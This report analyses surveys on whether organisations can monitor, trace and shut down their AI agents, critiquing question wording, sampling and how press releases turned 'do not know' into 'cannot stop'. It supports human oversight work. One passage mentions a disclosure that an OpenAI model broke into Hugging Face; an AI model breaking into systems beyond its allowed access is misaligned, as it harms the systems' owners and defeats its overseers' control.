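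Many organisations rely on employees to check the quality of AI output, but the checks are uneven. Help Net Security reports that 45% of business decision-makers in Avanade's survey believed their people used AI output without checking its accuracy or suitability. EY and Oxford Economics found that 62% of organisations had capable human judgement covering most or all of their agents, but only 23% applied it consistently to every agent.

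Formal reviews seem to catch problems that routine oversight misses. In EY's September survey, 92% of the US companies that put AI deployments through a formal assurance review found problems, and Neely reports that the reviews changed deployment decisions. Neither result shows how serious the problems were.

### Gravitee's results from October 2026

Gravitee repeated its survey in April and October 2026. For the October wave, Opinion Matters questioned 900 senior technology leaders, 600 in the US and 300 in the UK. Gravitee's *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (2026) reports that the share of agents that companies monitored and secured barely changed, from 56% in April to 57% in October. The December survey implies a share of about 53%, but the comparison is rough because the remaining 47% included only agents that were neither monitored nor secured. An agent that was monitored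 but not secured would therefore count towards the 53% in December but not towards the 57% in October.

Organisations with more than 150 agents rose from 7% to 16% of the sample between April and October. If the total number of agents grew while the monitored share stayed at 57%, the number of unmonitored agents grew too.

Over the same six months, the share of leaders who felt "very prepared" to respond to an agent incident fell from 47% to 29%, a change too large to be chance alone if the April sample was of similar size. Worse controls do not seem to be the cause, because the monitored share hardly moved. Larger fleets may be part of the reason. OpenAI also disclosed in July, between the two waves, that its model had broken into Hugging Face, which could have made leaders more realistic about what an agent can do. The share who believed that current regulation covers the risks of agents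 also fell, from 40% to 26%, which suggests a general loss of confidence.

In the October wave, only 17% of organisations gave each agent its own identity, and fewer than one in ten had a named person formally accountable for what their agents do. One in eight could fully reconstruct what an agent had done 30 days earlier, and 6% could revoke a rogue agent's access within an hour. The lack of separate identities may partly explain this, because an agent that uses several shared accounts takes longer to trace and cut off.

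Results by sector suggest that records are harder to keep for larger fleets of agents. Government bodies had the largest fleets (25% ran more than 150 agents) and the weakest traceability (8.8% could fully reconstruct an agent's actions). Financial companies had the strongest controls but also reported the most incidents (66%). They may run riskier agents or notice more of what goes wrong. If they notice more, a low number of reported incidents can be a sign of poor visibility.

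### Why estimates run from under a fifth to over nine tenths

The table sorts the main results by the share of respondents who fell short of each standard. Where a sponsor reported how many met the standard, the table gives the remainder, which may include people who were unsure.

| Fell short | Standard | Part of visibility | Survey | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | Can detect whether staff use unapproved AI tools | Existence | AvePoint, 2026; 750 enterprise leaders | SecureWorld |
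| 26% | Can detect unauthorised agents | Existence | EY, September 2026; 202 US decision-makers | Neely |
| 46% | Fully aware of the data agents can access | Reach | SailPoint, 2025; 353 IT professionals | TechRadar |
| 47% | Has a reliable agent inventory | Existence | Cequence, 2026; 202 technology and security leaders | Infosecurity Magazine |
| 47% of agents | Monitored or secured | Running | Gravitee, December 2025; 750 technology executives | Gravitee |
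| 48% | Monitors most or all agents live | Running | EY and Oxford Economics, July–August 2026; 1,754 leaders | EY |
| 53% | Can identify all agents | Existence | Okta, June 2026; 306 security chiefs | Okta |
| 56% | Can measure indicators such as response quality | Output | Splunk, 2026; 2,050 professionals | Splunk |
| 68% | Can clearly tell agents' actions from people's | Reach and records | Aembit, January 2026; 228 IT and security professionals | ITPro |
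| 77% | Can monitor all agents in real time | Running | Dataiku, December 2025–January 2026; 75 UK CIOs | Salivio |
| 77% | Has complete control over agents | Several | Rubrik; IT managers | Developments Today |
| About 88% | Can fully reconstruct an agent's actions from 30 days ago | Records | Gravitee, October 2026; 900 technology leaders | Gravitee |
| 92% | Has full visibility of AI identities | Existence | Saviynt, 2026; 235 security and IT chiefs | Dataconomy |

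The low figures come from questions about whether an organisation can detect anything at all. The figures near the top of the range come from standards with words such as "all", "real time", "complete" and "full", which an organisation fails if it has a single gap. TrendAI's figure of 31% for a lack of observability or auditability is towards the low end, and its wording includes none of these words.

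Differently worded questions could produce the whole range from the same companies. In a hypothetical group of 100 companies, 20 have no means of detecting unapproved agents, 30 can see fewer than half of their agents, 40 can see most and 10 can see all. A pollster who asks whether companies can detect unapproved agents will report that 20% cannot. One who asks whether they can see most of their agents will report that 50% cannot, and one who asks whether they can see all of them will report that 90% cannot. All three could truthfully describe their figure as the share of companies that "lack visibility".

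Two of the surveys give more direct evidence because each measured the same respondents against two standards. In Okta's survey, the share who could identify all their agents fell from 47% to under 30% when only strong agreement counted. In EY's larger survey, the share with human judgement over their agents fell from 62% to 23% when "most or all" became "every" and the judgement had to be consistent. A change of wording alone can therefore move a result by almost 40 points.

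Seeing all of its agents also becomes harder for a company as it adds more. If staff have an independent 95% chance of spotting each agent, the probability of spotting all 20 out of 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. For 150 agents it is less than 0.1%. In practice, missed agents tend to cluster, for instance in one department that never reports its tools, so the probability probably falls less steeply. But a company could get better at finding agents and still move from "can see all" to "cannot see all" because it has more of them.

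Differences in wording do not fully explain why the survey figures differ. A release carried by AAP, the Australian news agency, reports that two-thirds of organisations lack full visibility into their AI agents, while the *CISO AI Risk Report* gives a figure of 92% for AI identities. Part of that gap may come from what respondents had to count, since one agent can use several identities.

The gap between Gravitee's October results and EMA's is harder to explain. Gravitee found that 17% of organisations gave each agent its own identity, while EMA found that 54.5% required and enforced a unique identity for every agent. One in eight of Gravitee's respondents could fully reconstruct an agent's actions from 30 days earlier, while about 54% of EMA's could easily produce a complete audit trail for the same period. "Fully reconstruct" is perhaps a little stricter, because a complete audit trail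 may still leave staff unsure why one action led to another, but that could hardly account for a fourfold difference. The two questions about identity set practically the same standard. The companies in the two samples may differ a great deal, or many respondents may not know the answer and give the one their company's policy suggests.

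## How many organisations say they could stop an AI system

An organisation may have no way to stop an AI system, it may have one that nobody has tested, or its staff may not know how long a stop would take. A retailer with no way to stop its refund agent has to build one. If the retailer has a switch that staff have never tried, they may discover during an incident that it leaves one of the agent's access keys active. If staff have tested the switch but never timed it, it may still work within a minute.

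Read separately, the surveys show that few organisations have a tested procedure for stopping an AI system and that many specialists cannot estimate how long a stop would take. They give little evidence that most organisations have no means of stopping one. Press reports often describe all three problems as being unable to stop AI.

### Not knowing how long a stop would take

The most widely quoted figure comes from ISACA, a professional association for people who work in IT audit, security and governance. ISACA sells training and certificates in AI audit and AI security, so it gains if employers think they are unprepared. It surveyed more than 3,400 of these professionals worldwide for its 2026 AI Pulse Poll. Of those surveyed, 56% did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system if a security incident required it, 32% believed they could do it within 60 minutes, and 7% said it would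 take longer (ISACA, 2026).

Among those who gave a time, 32 out of every 39 expected to need an hour or less to shut down an AI system. The people who gave a time may not be typical, because most people who know how their employer would shut down a system probably work for one that has planned for it.

The three answers add up to 95%, and ISACA does not explain the remaining 5%. If the poll let respondents say they had no way to halt the system, at most about 5% did so. Otherwise, respondents with no way to halt it may have chosen "do not know". Either way, the 56% does not measure how many organisations cannot stop their AI.

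Some respondents may not have known how long a stop would take because they work in roles such as privacy or audit and never have to switch anything off, even if their company's operations staff could do it in minutes. ISACA also asked about "an AI system" without specifying which. Closing a chatbot might take a minute and tracing every key of an agent might take a day, so someone who knows both systems well might be unable to answer. Still, if the people who audit and secure a company's AI don't know how long a stop would take, the company has probably not rehearsed one with them.

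ISACA's 32% also looks high next to Gravitee's October survey, in which 6% of organisations could revoke a rogue agent's access within an hour. Revoking access requires staff to find every credential, and ISACA's respondents may have been thinking of a quicker way to halt a system, such as turning off a server.

ISACA surveyed 681 professionals in Europe between 6 and 22 February. ISACA's *Most organisations cannot say how quickly they could halt an AI system* (2026) reports that 59% did not know how quickly their organisation could halt one, and 21% said it could do so within half an hour. The worldwide figure of 32% was for halting a system within an hour, so the lower European figure does not show that European organisations are slower. The difference between the 59% in Europe and the 56% worldwide who did not know is small enough to be chance.

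In ISACA's European results, 59% of respondents did not know how long their organisation would take to stop a compromised AI system, and 21% said half an hour or less, so no more than 20% can have given a longer time. These answers do not support ISACA's conclusion that in most organisations such a system could run unchecked for more than half an hour, because the 59% may include some organisations that could stop it quickly and others that could not.

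#### How "do not know" became "cannot"

Several publications turned ISACA's result into a claim about organisations' ability to stop AI systems. The most direct example is the headline of Intelligibberish's *56% of Security Pros Can't Kill Their AI Systems* (2026), although the article gives the figure correctly. The OECD's *European Companies Face AI Governance Gaps Amid Rapid Adoption* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, includes a summary marked as AI-generated, which claims that most organisations "lack the ability to quickly stop malfunctioning AI systems". Readers may give this claim more weight than a headline because of the OECD's name, though the entry carries a notice that it does not represent the organisation's official views.

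SecurityBrief UK's *European firms lack AI shutdown plans, survey finds* (2026) treats not knowing how long a shutdown would take as not having a plan for one. A company can have a shutdown plan even if some of its auditors don't know how long it would take to carry out, and ISACA asked about plans in a separate question.

TechRadar's *Over half of UK businesses have no idea how fast they could* wrongly attributes the 59% to UK businesses. ISACA issued the release from London, which may explain the mistake, but the 681 respondents came from across Europe, and ISACA does not say how many worked in the UK. They were also individual specialists, and several may have worked for the same company. TechRadar adds that only 38% of workers can "accurately pinpoint" who is accountable for AI, but 38% is the share who named the board or an executive. Respondents who named someone else may have been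 right about their own company.

### Whether a shutdown procedure exists and staff have tested it

ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) reports that 39% of respondents did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems, and 56% did not know how quickly they could halt a system. At least 17% of all respondents could therefore answer the first question but not the second.

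ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* reports that only 12% of respondents had a documented process for stopping an AI system that their organisation tested regularly. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Adoption Outpaces Safety Policies, Leaving Organizations Exposed to Cyber Risk* reports that 20% had any such process. If so, about 8% had a process that they did not test regularly, and up to 41% had none.

The 20% may instead have been a separate group whose organisations had a process but did not test it regularly. In that case, 32% had a process and no more than 29% had none. ISACA's two articles do not give the figure needed to tell which reading is correct. On either reading, only a small minority of organisations have a regularly tested process, and far fewer than 56% of respondents reported having no process.

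An organisation with no documented process may still be able to stop an AI system, because its staff may know how to disable an account or disconnect a server. ISACA's figures do not show how common this is. Of the respondents, 32% expected to be able to halt an AI system within an hour, but only 12% had a regularly tested process, so at least 20% expected to do it without one. Some of these respondents may have had a documented process that their organisation rarely or never tested, and others may have had none. Some of their estimates are probably too optimistic, since nobody had regularly checked them.

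Testing a shutdown procedure can reveal problems that are not apparent on paper. Sumeet Chabria, who runs the consultancy Thoughtlinks and was formerly a technology executive at Bank of America, said staff have to settle in advance who has the authority to stop the system, what event triggers the stop, what replaces the system afterwards, and who informs the regulator and the customers. A company that has settled none of these questions may lose hours deciding whether to stop a system, even if it has a working switch.

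### Who would be responsible, and who could explain the failure

Uncertainty about responsibility could slow that decision. When ISACA asked who would ultimately be responsible if an AI system caused harm or a serious error, 28% named the board or executives, 18% the chief information or technology officer, and 13% the chief information security officer, while 20% did not know. The 20% are a clearer sign of a problem than the spread across job titles, which may reflect that many companies assign responsibility for AI to different roles.

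Infosecurity Magazine's *Most Cybersecurity Staff Don't Know How Fast They Could Stop a Cyber-Attack* attributes part of the uncertainty about speed to confusion over responsibility. This is plausible, but ISACA does not report whether the same respondents were unsure about both, and the two groups are small enough that they might not overlap at all. The person responsible for harm may also be different from the one who can order a halt. For example, a board may be ultimately responsible while a night-shift engineer has permission to turn off the agent.

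ISACA also asked whether organisations could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to their leadership or regulators. Its global release reports "high confidence" among 43% of respondents and little or none among 27%. However, an ISACA blog post (2026) describes the 43% as "completely or fairly confident", which is weaker. In Europe, 42% were confident, but only 11% were completely confident. The share with very high confidence is therefore probably much closer to one in ten than to four in ten. This would fit Gravitee's finding that one organisation in eight could fully reconstruct what an agent had done a month earlier.

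Organisations also differ in how often they need an emergency stop. In ISACA's global poll, 36% of respondents said people approved most AI actions before the system carried them out. Another 26% said people reviewed selected decisions afterwards, 11% said people stepped in only after an alert, and 20% did not know. An employee who approves each refund can halt a run of wrong ones by refusing the next. An organisation that reviews actions afterwards has to find the error and then stop the system, so it depends far more on an emergency stop.

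### How many organisations have a kill switch

Kiteworks, which sells software for exchanging and controlling sensitive data, asked about kill switches more directly in its *Data Security and Compliance Risk Forecast Report* (2025). Of the 225 security, IT and risk leaders surveyed, 60% said their organisation had no kill switch for AI agents. Kiteworks describes these organisations as unable to terminate a misbehaving agent quickly. Frank Balonis, its chief information security officer, wrote in TechInformed that most of the security chiefs he asks cannot stop an agent.

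The 60% figure may overstate the problem. A company without a dedicated kill switch might still be able to disable an agent's account within minutes. Some companies may also have had no agents to stop, since all had agentic AI on their roadmap but not necessarily in use. Of the organisations just starting with AI, 79% had no kill switch, compared with 46% of technology companies. Among government bodies, 76% had none, and Kiteworks reports that 90% of government bodies had no plans for agents that make decisions.

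#### Two figures for the same control

Kiteworks surveyed another 459 security, compliance and technology professionals in the second quarter of 2026. Its *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk Report* (2026) gives the share of organisations with a kill switch as 30% in some passages and 21% in others.

A note on measurement partly explains the difference between the two figures. Kiteworks defines the 30% as organisations with a formal, documented ability to terminate agents on demand, and says it measured the automatic ending of sessions separately. The 21% may be the share with automatic termination, since the report describes the remaining 79% as having "no automated mechanism" to terminate an agent. But the report calls both capabilities kill switches and never sets out the two questions side by side.

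A difference in who answered does not explain why one figure is 30% and the other is 21%. Of the organisations surveyed, 64% had AI in production. If the 30% applied only to those organisations, it would equal 19% of the whole sample, which is close to 21% but not the same.

Kiteworks' blog post *AI Governance Gap Continues Growing* (2026) describes the 79% in a third way, as organisations that lack a *tested* kill switch. That would include organisations with an untested switch, whereas a figure for organisations with no switch at all would exclude them. The full report uses the 79% figure for deployment and gives a separate figure for testing.

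#### Whether the gap widened

Kiteworks claims that the gap grew from 60% to 79%. According to its blog post, the company had forecast that about 60% of organisations would still lack a tested kill switch by the 2026 survey. But in the forecast report, 60% is the share of organisations that had no kill switch when Kiteworks surveyed them in 2025, and the report does not mention testing.

Kiteworks actually projected that 26% to 36% of organisations would still have no kill switch at the end of 2026. The lower figure assumes that all of the 34% that planned to add one would do so, and the higher figure that 70% of those plans would succeed. Kiteworks appears to have missed by much more than it admits, but it ran the second survey around the middle of the year, when companies still had months to carry out their plans.

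The table compares the controls that both surveys covered, with the wording of each.

| Control | In place, 2025 survey | In place, 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Kill switch | 40% | 30% (formal, documented ability) or 21% (automated mechanism) |
| Anomaly detection | 40% | 31% (with behavioural monitoring) |
| Human in the loop | 59% | 30% (review of high-risk actions) |
| Limits on an agent's purpose | 37% | 26% |

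If the surveys were comparable, the 30% figure would mean that a quarter of the organisations with a kill switch gave it up within about half a year, and the 21% figure would mean that almost half did. Neither is likely, because companies were planning to add such controls at the time. The share with human oversight also fell by 29 points, which would be an extraordinary change in so short a time.

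Differences in the samples and questions are a more likely explanation. The 2025 survey included Australian organisations, 57% of which had a kill switch, while the 2026 sample came almost entirely from Europe, North America, the Middle East and Africa. Several questions were also stricter in 2026. A respondent whose company can turn off an agent but has never written down the procedure could have answered yes in 2025 and no in 2026.

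The fall from 40% to 30% does not establish that the gap widened, because the samples were not random and the wording changed. If both samples had been random, with 225 and 459 respondents, a fall of that size would be a little too large for chance alone. The only finding common to both surveys is that most organisations had no formal kill switch.

#### Why 79% and 23% do not fit together

Kiteworks also reports that 23% of organisations with AI in production had never tested their ability to terminate an agent. The 23% figure would be surprisingly low if 79% of all organisations lacked a tested switch.

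About 294 respondents (64%) had AI in production. Of these, about 68 (23%) said they had never tested termination, and about 226 gave some other answer. Only about 96 people in the entire sample (21%) had a kill switch, so at least 130 of those 226 did not have one.

Those 130 people may have chosen an answer such as "do not know" or "we have no such capability", in which case the 23% covers only part of the untested group. Or they may have tested something they did not count as a kill switch, such as disabling an account by hand. If many of them did that, far more than 21% of organisations can stop an agent.

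Kiteworks does not give the other answers to the question about testing, so the figures do not show which of these explanations is correct. The 23% applies to all organisations with AI in production, including those without a kill switch, so the two figures cannot be added together as if 79% had no switch and 23% of the rest had never tried theirs.

Many organisations also depend on an outside company to stop part of a system. In the 2026 survey, 19% had never tested whether they could revoke a third party's access. If one of them rents its agent from a vendor, it would be unsure whether its main way of stopping the agent works, even if staff regularly test the switches on systems they run themselves.

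### Whether companies can watch AI better than they can stop it

In Kiteworks' 2025 survey, 58% of organisations had continuous monitoring of their AI but only 40% had a kill switch, so at least 18% could monitor an agent without having a dedicated way to turn it off. This suggests the opposite problem from the one usually described in reports on AI at work, where managers want to stop systems they cannot see. The gap is central to Balonis's argument that companies have spent their money on monitoring AI rather than on being able to stop it. If he is right, a kill switch is the control that the managers asking for one most lack.

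Kiteworks puts the gap between controls for watching AI systems and controls for stopping them at 15 to 20 percentage points, but this depends on how it groups the controls. It counts continuous monitoring (58%), a human in the loop (59%) and data minimisation (56%), which means giving an agent only the data it needs, as watching. It counts kill switches (40%), limits on purpose (37%) and network isolation (45%) as stopping. The gap between a single watching control and a single stopping control ranges from 11 to 22 points.

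Kiteworks classifies three controls as ways of watching an AI agent, but two of them also restrict what it can do. An employee who has to approve each action can prevent a wrong one, and an agent without access to customer records cannot leak them. The third control, continuous monitoring, does not itself restrict the agent.

Monitoring is also of limited use without an alarm. Only 40% of organisations in the 2025 survey had anomaly detection for AI, the same share as had a kill switch. At least 18% therefore had continuous monitoring but nothing to alert them to unusual behaviour. Such an organisation might have every wrong refund displayed on a screen and still not notice the errors until a customer complained.

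The 2026 survey had a similar result. 31% of organisations had AI-specific anomaly detection and behavioural monitoring, while 30% had a formal kill switch and 21% had an automated one. The gap between monitoring and shutdown capability is therefore 1 or 10 percentage points, depending on which type of kill switch is counted.

Small differences between these controls are not very meaningful. In the same survey, 33% of organisations said they forwarded AI access logs to a central security system, but only 29% said they generated any such logs. Kiteworks acknowledges that this is impossible and suggests that some respondents described their intentions or policy. Respondents could also have overstated their use of kill switches and monitoring in this way.

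Kill switches were not more common than monitoring in any of Kiteworks' comparisons, so a company that lacks a kill switch cannot be assumed to lack visibility as well. However, the results do not establish that companies are much better at monitoring AI than at stopping it.

### The survey behind "72% of banks lack kill switches"

American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* takes its headline figure from a survey of 230 US banking professionals. Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software and services to banks, ran the survey in April 2026 and published the full results in its *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026).

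The question was: "In which area of AI incident response is your institution least prepared?" Respondents chose one of four areas:

- regulatory reporting for AI failures (38%)
- kill-switch protocols for models (34%)
- customer remediation, or preparedness for adversarial attacks (28% between them)

The 72% is the sum of the first two shares. Only 79 of the 230 respondents (34%) chose kill switches as the area in which their bank was least prepared, and that answer does not mean the bank lacked one. Even a bank that is well prepared in all four areas has one in which it is least prepared. A respondent whose bank had no kill switch could also have chosen regulatory reporting because that was in an even worse state. The share of banks without a kill switch could therefore be lower or higher than 34%.

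The survey shows that bankers see reporting and kill switches as weaker than the other two areas. Together they received 72% of the answers, whereas any two areas would have received about half if respondents had chosen at random.

The survey question was about preparedness, but Wolters Kluwer's own press release (2026) describes the 34% as saying that kill-switch protocols "aren't in place". American Banker's headline then combined this group with the respondents who chose regulatory reporting, and called them all banks that lack these measures. CIMCON, which sells risk-management software, concludes in *SR 26-2 Regulates Your Models, Not Your AI Agents* that nearly three in four banks are not confident they could shut down a malfunctioning AI system, although more than half of that group had chosen regulatory reporting. Corporate Compliance Insights accurately reports that about 72% of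 respondents named one of these two areas as the one where they felt least prepared.

The bankers' concern may still be justified. Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, told American Banker about the trading firm Knight Capital, which accidentally reactivated an old trading program in August 2012 and lost $440 million within 45 minutes. A bank that took 45 minutes to halt such a program would still be in the better-prepared group in ISACA's poll, which said it could stop a system within an hour.

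Meghji argues that the harder problem is knowing when to use the switch, because most institutions have not defined what abnormal behaviour looks like. He also warns that stopping an AI system while it is processing payments or screening for fraud can itself cause an incident if nothing is ready to take over. He recommends slowing the system down first, then restricting it, then requiring human approval, and stopping it completely only if those measures fail. A bank with these intermediate steps might be better able to limit damage than one with a single off switch, even if it describes its kill-switch protocol as unfinished.

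### How many companies have already shut down an agent

Sinch, which sells messaging and other communications services to companies, surveyed 2,527 senior decision-makers in 10 countries about past behaviour rather than preparedness. The University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* reports that 74% of them said their company had rolled back or shut down a customer-facing AI agent after deploying it.

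About three-quarters of organisations in Sinch's survey had already withdrawn at least one agent. This is the strongest survey evidence against the idea that most companies have no means of stopping one, although a widely repeated figure is that 35% of organisations can't shut down a rogue agent. The Sinch result also suggests that a company can withdraw an agent without what Kiteworks calls a formal kill switch, since only 21% to 30% of organisations in the Kiteworks survey had one. The two samples differ, so the comparison is rough.

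The result does not show how quickly these companies acted. A "rollback" could mean an emergency halt, or a decision made over several weeks to return to an earlier version or to human staff. Customer-facing agents are also among the easiest to stop, because the company knows they exist, customers complain when they go wrong, and staff can often remove them from a website or phone line. An agent that an employee built to move data between internal systems may have none of these advantages.

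Sinch found that 62% of companies had agents in production. If this figure and the withdrawal figure both cover all respondents, at least 36% had withdrawn an agent and were running others. At least 12% had withdrawn an agent and had none in production, so the withdrawal may have ended their use of agents, at least for a while.

The most common reason for a rollback was exposure of customer data, followed by false output or damage to the brand. In 16% of cases, the company stopped the agent but could not work out what had gone wrong.

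Companies with the most mature governance had a higher rate of rollbacks, at 81%. Daniel Morris, Sinch's chief product officer, argues that these companies don't fail more often but notice failures sooner. That is plausible, because a company with poor monitoring may leave a faulty agent running. But mature companies may also have more agents. If each agent has a 20% chance of being rolled back, a company with 5 agents has a 67% chance of at least one rollback, and a company with 10 has an 89% chance. This difference would exist even if both companies monitored their agents equally well. Some companies might also have improved their governance after a rollback.

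Kiteworks' 2026 survey gives a much lower figure for a similar event. It found that 22% of organisations with AI deployed had revised, rolled back or restricted at least one deployment in the previous 12 months because of data security concerns. Sinch did not limit the reason or, apparently, the period, and it asked only about customer-facing agents, where mistakes are most visible. Neither company reports how long the faulty systems ran before anyone stopped them.

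## How far these surveys can be trusted

Nearly all the figures on monitoring and shutdown come from commissioned surveys. These surveys can show that a problem is common, but they are much less reliable for measuring how common it is or whether it is growing. One reason is the sponsors' commercial interest, but the way pollsters find respondents probably matters at least as much.

### How a company commissions a survey

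The sponsor of a commissioned survey wants publicity for a subject close to its product. It hires a polling firm and usually has a say in the questions. The pollster typically sends them to an opt-in panel, a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys, often for a small payment, and keeps the answers of those who say they hold the right kind of job. Each respondent answers for a whole organisation. The sponsor then chooses which results go into its press release.

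WRITER, which sells a platform for AI agents, worked with Workplace Intelligence to survey 1,200 top executives and 1,200 employees. Workplace Intelligence is a research agency that offers to help companies "tell their workplace story". Its *Case Study* of the project includes a client's praise for the agency's ability to "correctly predict and plug into the zeitgeist", which is useful in a publicity campaign but is not evidence of accuracy.

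A sponsor can get a striking headline from accurate figures by combining mild and strong answers. WitnessAI's *The Hidden Cost of Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that 91% of 300 US executives were concerned that AI agents increase financial risk. That total includes 32% who were only "slightly concerned" and 13% who were extremely concerned. WitnessAI, which sells AI monitoring, published the full breakdown of answers. TrendAI's releases do not include one, so the meaning of its "unsure" group remains unclear.

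Results also tend to suit the sponsor. Jitterbit (2026), which sells automation software, found that only 2.5% of organisations reported a failed AI project or a negative return, and that 78% of AI automation projects delivered moderate to high value. In WRITER's survey, 29% of leaders saw a significant return from generative AI and 48% called its adoption a massive disappointment. Jitterbit needs its customers to believe that automation works, while WRITER is looking for companies unhappy with the AI they have. Both results may be accurate, because Jitterbit counts a project of "moderate" value as a success and WRITER perhaps does not.

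The samples probably contain too many heavy users of AI. WRITER's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026) reports that 97% of executives said their company had deployed AI agents in the past year. Several months later, only 70% of WitnessAI's respondents were using agents, even with pilots included. In Deloitte's survey from the autumn of 2025, the figure for at least moderate use was 23%, although the question was stricter.

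### What the margin of error leaves out

For a random sample, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The margin of error for a survey result is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of respondents who gave a particular answer and n is the number of respondents. About 95 of every 100 random samples would give a result within this margin of the true share. The margin is widest at p = 0.5, where it is about 6.5 percentage points for Kiteworks' 225 respondents in 2025, 1.6 points for TrendAI's 3,700 and 6.9 points for Cequence's 202.

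The margin-of-error formula assumes that participants were chosen at random. On an opt-in panel, managers who never signed up cannot be selected, and those who did sign up may differ from them in ways that affect the answers.

Suppose 30% of all companies have no way to stop an agent, and managers at those companies are twice as likely as others to complete a survey on AI risk. The survey would then show that 46% have no way to stop one (0.6 ÷ 1.3). With 3,700 respondents, the calculated margin of error would be 1.6 points, but the result would be 16 points too high. Adding respondents would shrink the margin but not the error. The survey could equally understate the share, if managers at badly prepared companies avoid such surveys.

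Pollsters can partly correct an unrepresentative sample by weighting, which means counting some answers more heavily so that the sample matches the population in, for example, company size or country. But they can only weight by characteristics whose true distribution they know, and nobody has a reliable count of companies with a kill switch.

Careless answers cause another error, and they distort small percentages most. If the true share is 5% and one respondent in ten picks yes or no at random, the survey will report 9.5%, nearly double. People who exaggerate their job title to qualify for a paid survey may also answer almost at random, since they have to guess.

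The margin of error is best treated as the minimum uncertainty in a result. A difference between two results may well be chance if it is smaller than the margin, and even a larger one may still come from who answered the survey.

### Where "35% cannot shut down a rogue agent" comes from

The claim that 35% of organisations cannot shut down a rogue agent comes from WRITER's survey, which ran from 17 December 2025 to 25 January 2026. It included 1,200 executives in the US, the UK, Ireland, the Benelux countries, France and Germany, at organisations with 100 to more than 10,000 employees. According to WRITER's press release, 35% of these executives said they "aren't very confident" they could "pull the plug" on a rogue agent that was causing financial or reputational damage.

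About 420 executives were not "very confident" that they could stop the agent, but this group may include some who were fairly confident they could. The release does not give the question or the answer options, so the size of that subgroup is unknown.

The wording became more definite almost at once. WRITER's blog post of 7 April says the 35% "couldn't immediately" pull the plug. The company's download page, *AI adoption in the enterprise* (2026), says instead that 23% of top executives are unable to stop a rogue agent. The 23% may be those who chose the most negative answer, in which case the other 12% were only unsure. The figure could also be a mistake, because the same page gives 23% as the share of companies that see a significant return from agents.

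The download page also raises doubts about who answered. It divides respondents equally among human resources, finance, legal, marketing, sales and "CS" (probably customer service), with no IT or security department. This breakdown may cover only the employees, whom WRITER describes as non-technical, since a chief executive belongs to no department. If it covers the executives too, the survey left out the people who would switch off an agent. The page lists Australia among the countries surveyed and omits Ireland and Benelux, so at least one of WRITER's two descriptions of the sample is wrong.

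In a May article for the software developer SoftwareSeni, *The 35% Problem*, Wondrasek (2026) restated the result as a claim that 35% of organisations "cannot shut down a rogue AI agent once it's deployed". He dated the survey to April–May 2026, months after it had ended. He called its methodology unverified but thought Kiteworks' finding that 60% had no kill switch corroborated the figure. The two surveys asked different people different questions, and their results are 25 percentage points apart, so one can hardly confirm the other.

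The same two numbers appeared in September in *The Audit Trail That Doesn’t Exist* (2026), a blog post by the content marketing director of the market research company IDC. It states that "IDC research finds" 60% of security leaders lack basic containment controls and 35% cannot shut down a rogue agent "once it's deployed". The post names no survey, sample or date. IDC may have run its own survey and happened to get the same numbers, but it more likely took them from Wondrasek or from another article that had already combined them. A reader who finds the 35% under both names could easily count it as two separate findings.

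In Okta's survey of security chiefs, who do this work, 5% said their company could not identify or stop rogue AI at all. Even if careless answers affected that result, it is far below WRITER's 35%. WRITER's figure is reasonable evidence that many executives have doubts about an emergency stop, but not of the share of organisations that have no means of stopping an agent.

### Leaders report more control than the people below them

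In WitnessAI's survey, which the Harris Poll ran online in May 2026, 68% of the 100 top executives and 46% of the 200 vice presidents had full confidence in their visibility into AI tools and agents. This 22-point gap is larger than the gap of about 11 points that chance alone could explain between random samples of these sizes. The two groups also differed on real-time visibility (62% against 44%) and on whether AI governance was formal and enforced across the organisation (71% against 55%).

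The mix of job titles therefore affects the headline figure. The Harris Poll questioned one top executive for every two vice presidents, and 53% of all respondents had full confidence in visibility. If it had questioned 200 top executives and 100 vice presidents instead, and each group had answered in the same proportions as before, the figure would have been 61%.

The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, found a similar split. In Backslash Security's *2026 SANS AI Survey* (2026), 50% of leaders but only 36% of practitioners said their organisation had a formal AI risk programme. Backslash sells security software, but this comparison is harder to dismiss than most because both groups answered the same question, so the wording cannot explain the gap.

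Rick Caccia, WitnessAI's chief executive, offers one explanation for the gap between top executives' and vice presidents' answers. When the board asks about risk, the security chief lists the products the company has bought, and the top executives conclude that the company is covered. Vice presidents, who are closer to the deployments, may know which of those products are not fully set up. But the two groups probably worked at different companies, so some of the gap could reflect real differences between those companies. A better test would be to ask a top executive and an engineer at each company the same question, then check both answers against the company's systems.

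### Confidence is higher than the practices behind it

Respondents also report more control when the question is general. WanAware, which sells software for monitoring IT systems, asked IT leaders about rogue agents. According to IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent*, nine in ten believed they could find such an agent, while 26% thought they could gauge its effects within minutes. At least 64% therefore believed they could find a rogue agent but did not expect to gauge its effects that quickly.

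These answers are compatible, because a retailer can identify and disable an agent that is paying wrong refunds long before anyone has added up the losses. The 26% figure would matter more if staff had to know the size of the damage before they could order a halt.

WanAware has reported overconfidence before. WanAware (2025) described a "confidence gap" between IT managers, who trusted their inventory of equipment and software, and other departments, which mostly did not. In another survey of 600 leaders, 80% claimed they could detect and contain a cyber incident within eight hours. WanAware contrasted this with IBM's finding that attackers stay undetected for an average of 181 days. But IBM's average covers data breaches, while "cyber incident" also includes minor infections that staff fix within hours. The leaders may be overconfident, but this comparison does not show that they are.

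Cequence's survey has a stronger apparent contradiction. Cequence reports that 94% of respondents were confident their agents did not have more access than they needed, but only 33% gave agents the minimum access. According to TechInformed, the 94% were "very or somewhat" confident, and the 33% concerned the access given to new agents. A company might give a new agent broad access and reduce it later, so a respondent could truthfully report being confident without giving new agents the minimum access.

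That defence works only if the company trims the access. Another 38% gave agents broad access and reviewed it periodically, which leaves about 29% that gave broad access and reviewed it rarely or never. So at least 23% of all respondents (94% + 29% − 100%) were confident that their agents had no excess access even though their company gave broad access and rarely or never reviewed it, and the basis for their confidence is unclear.

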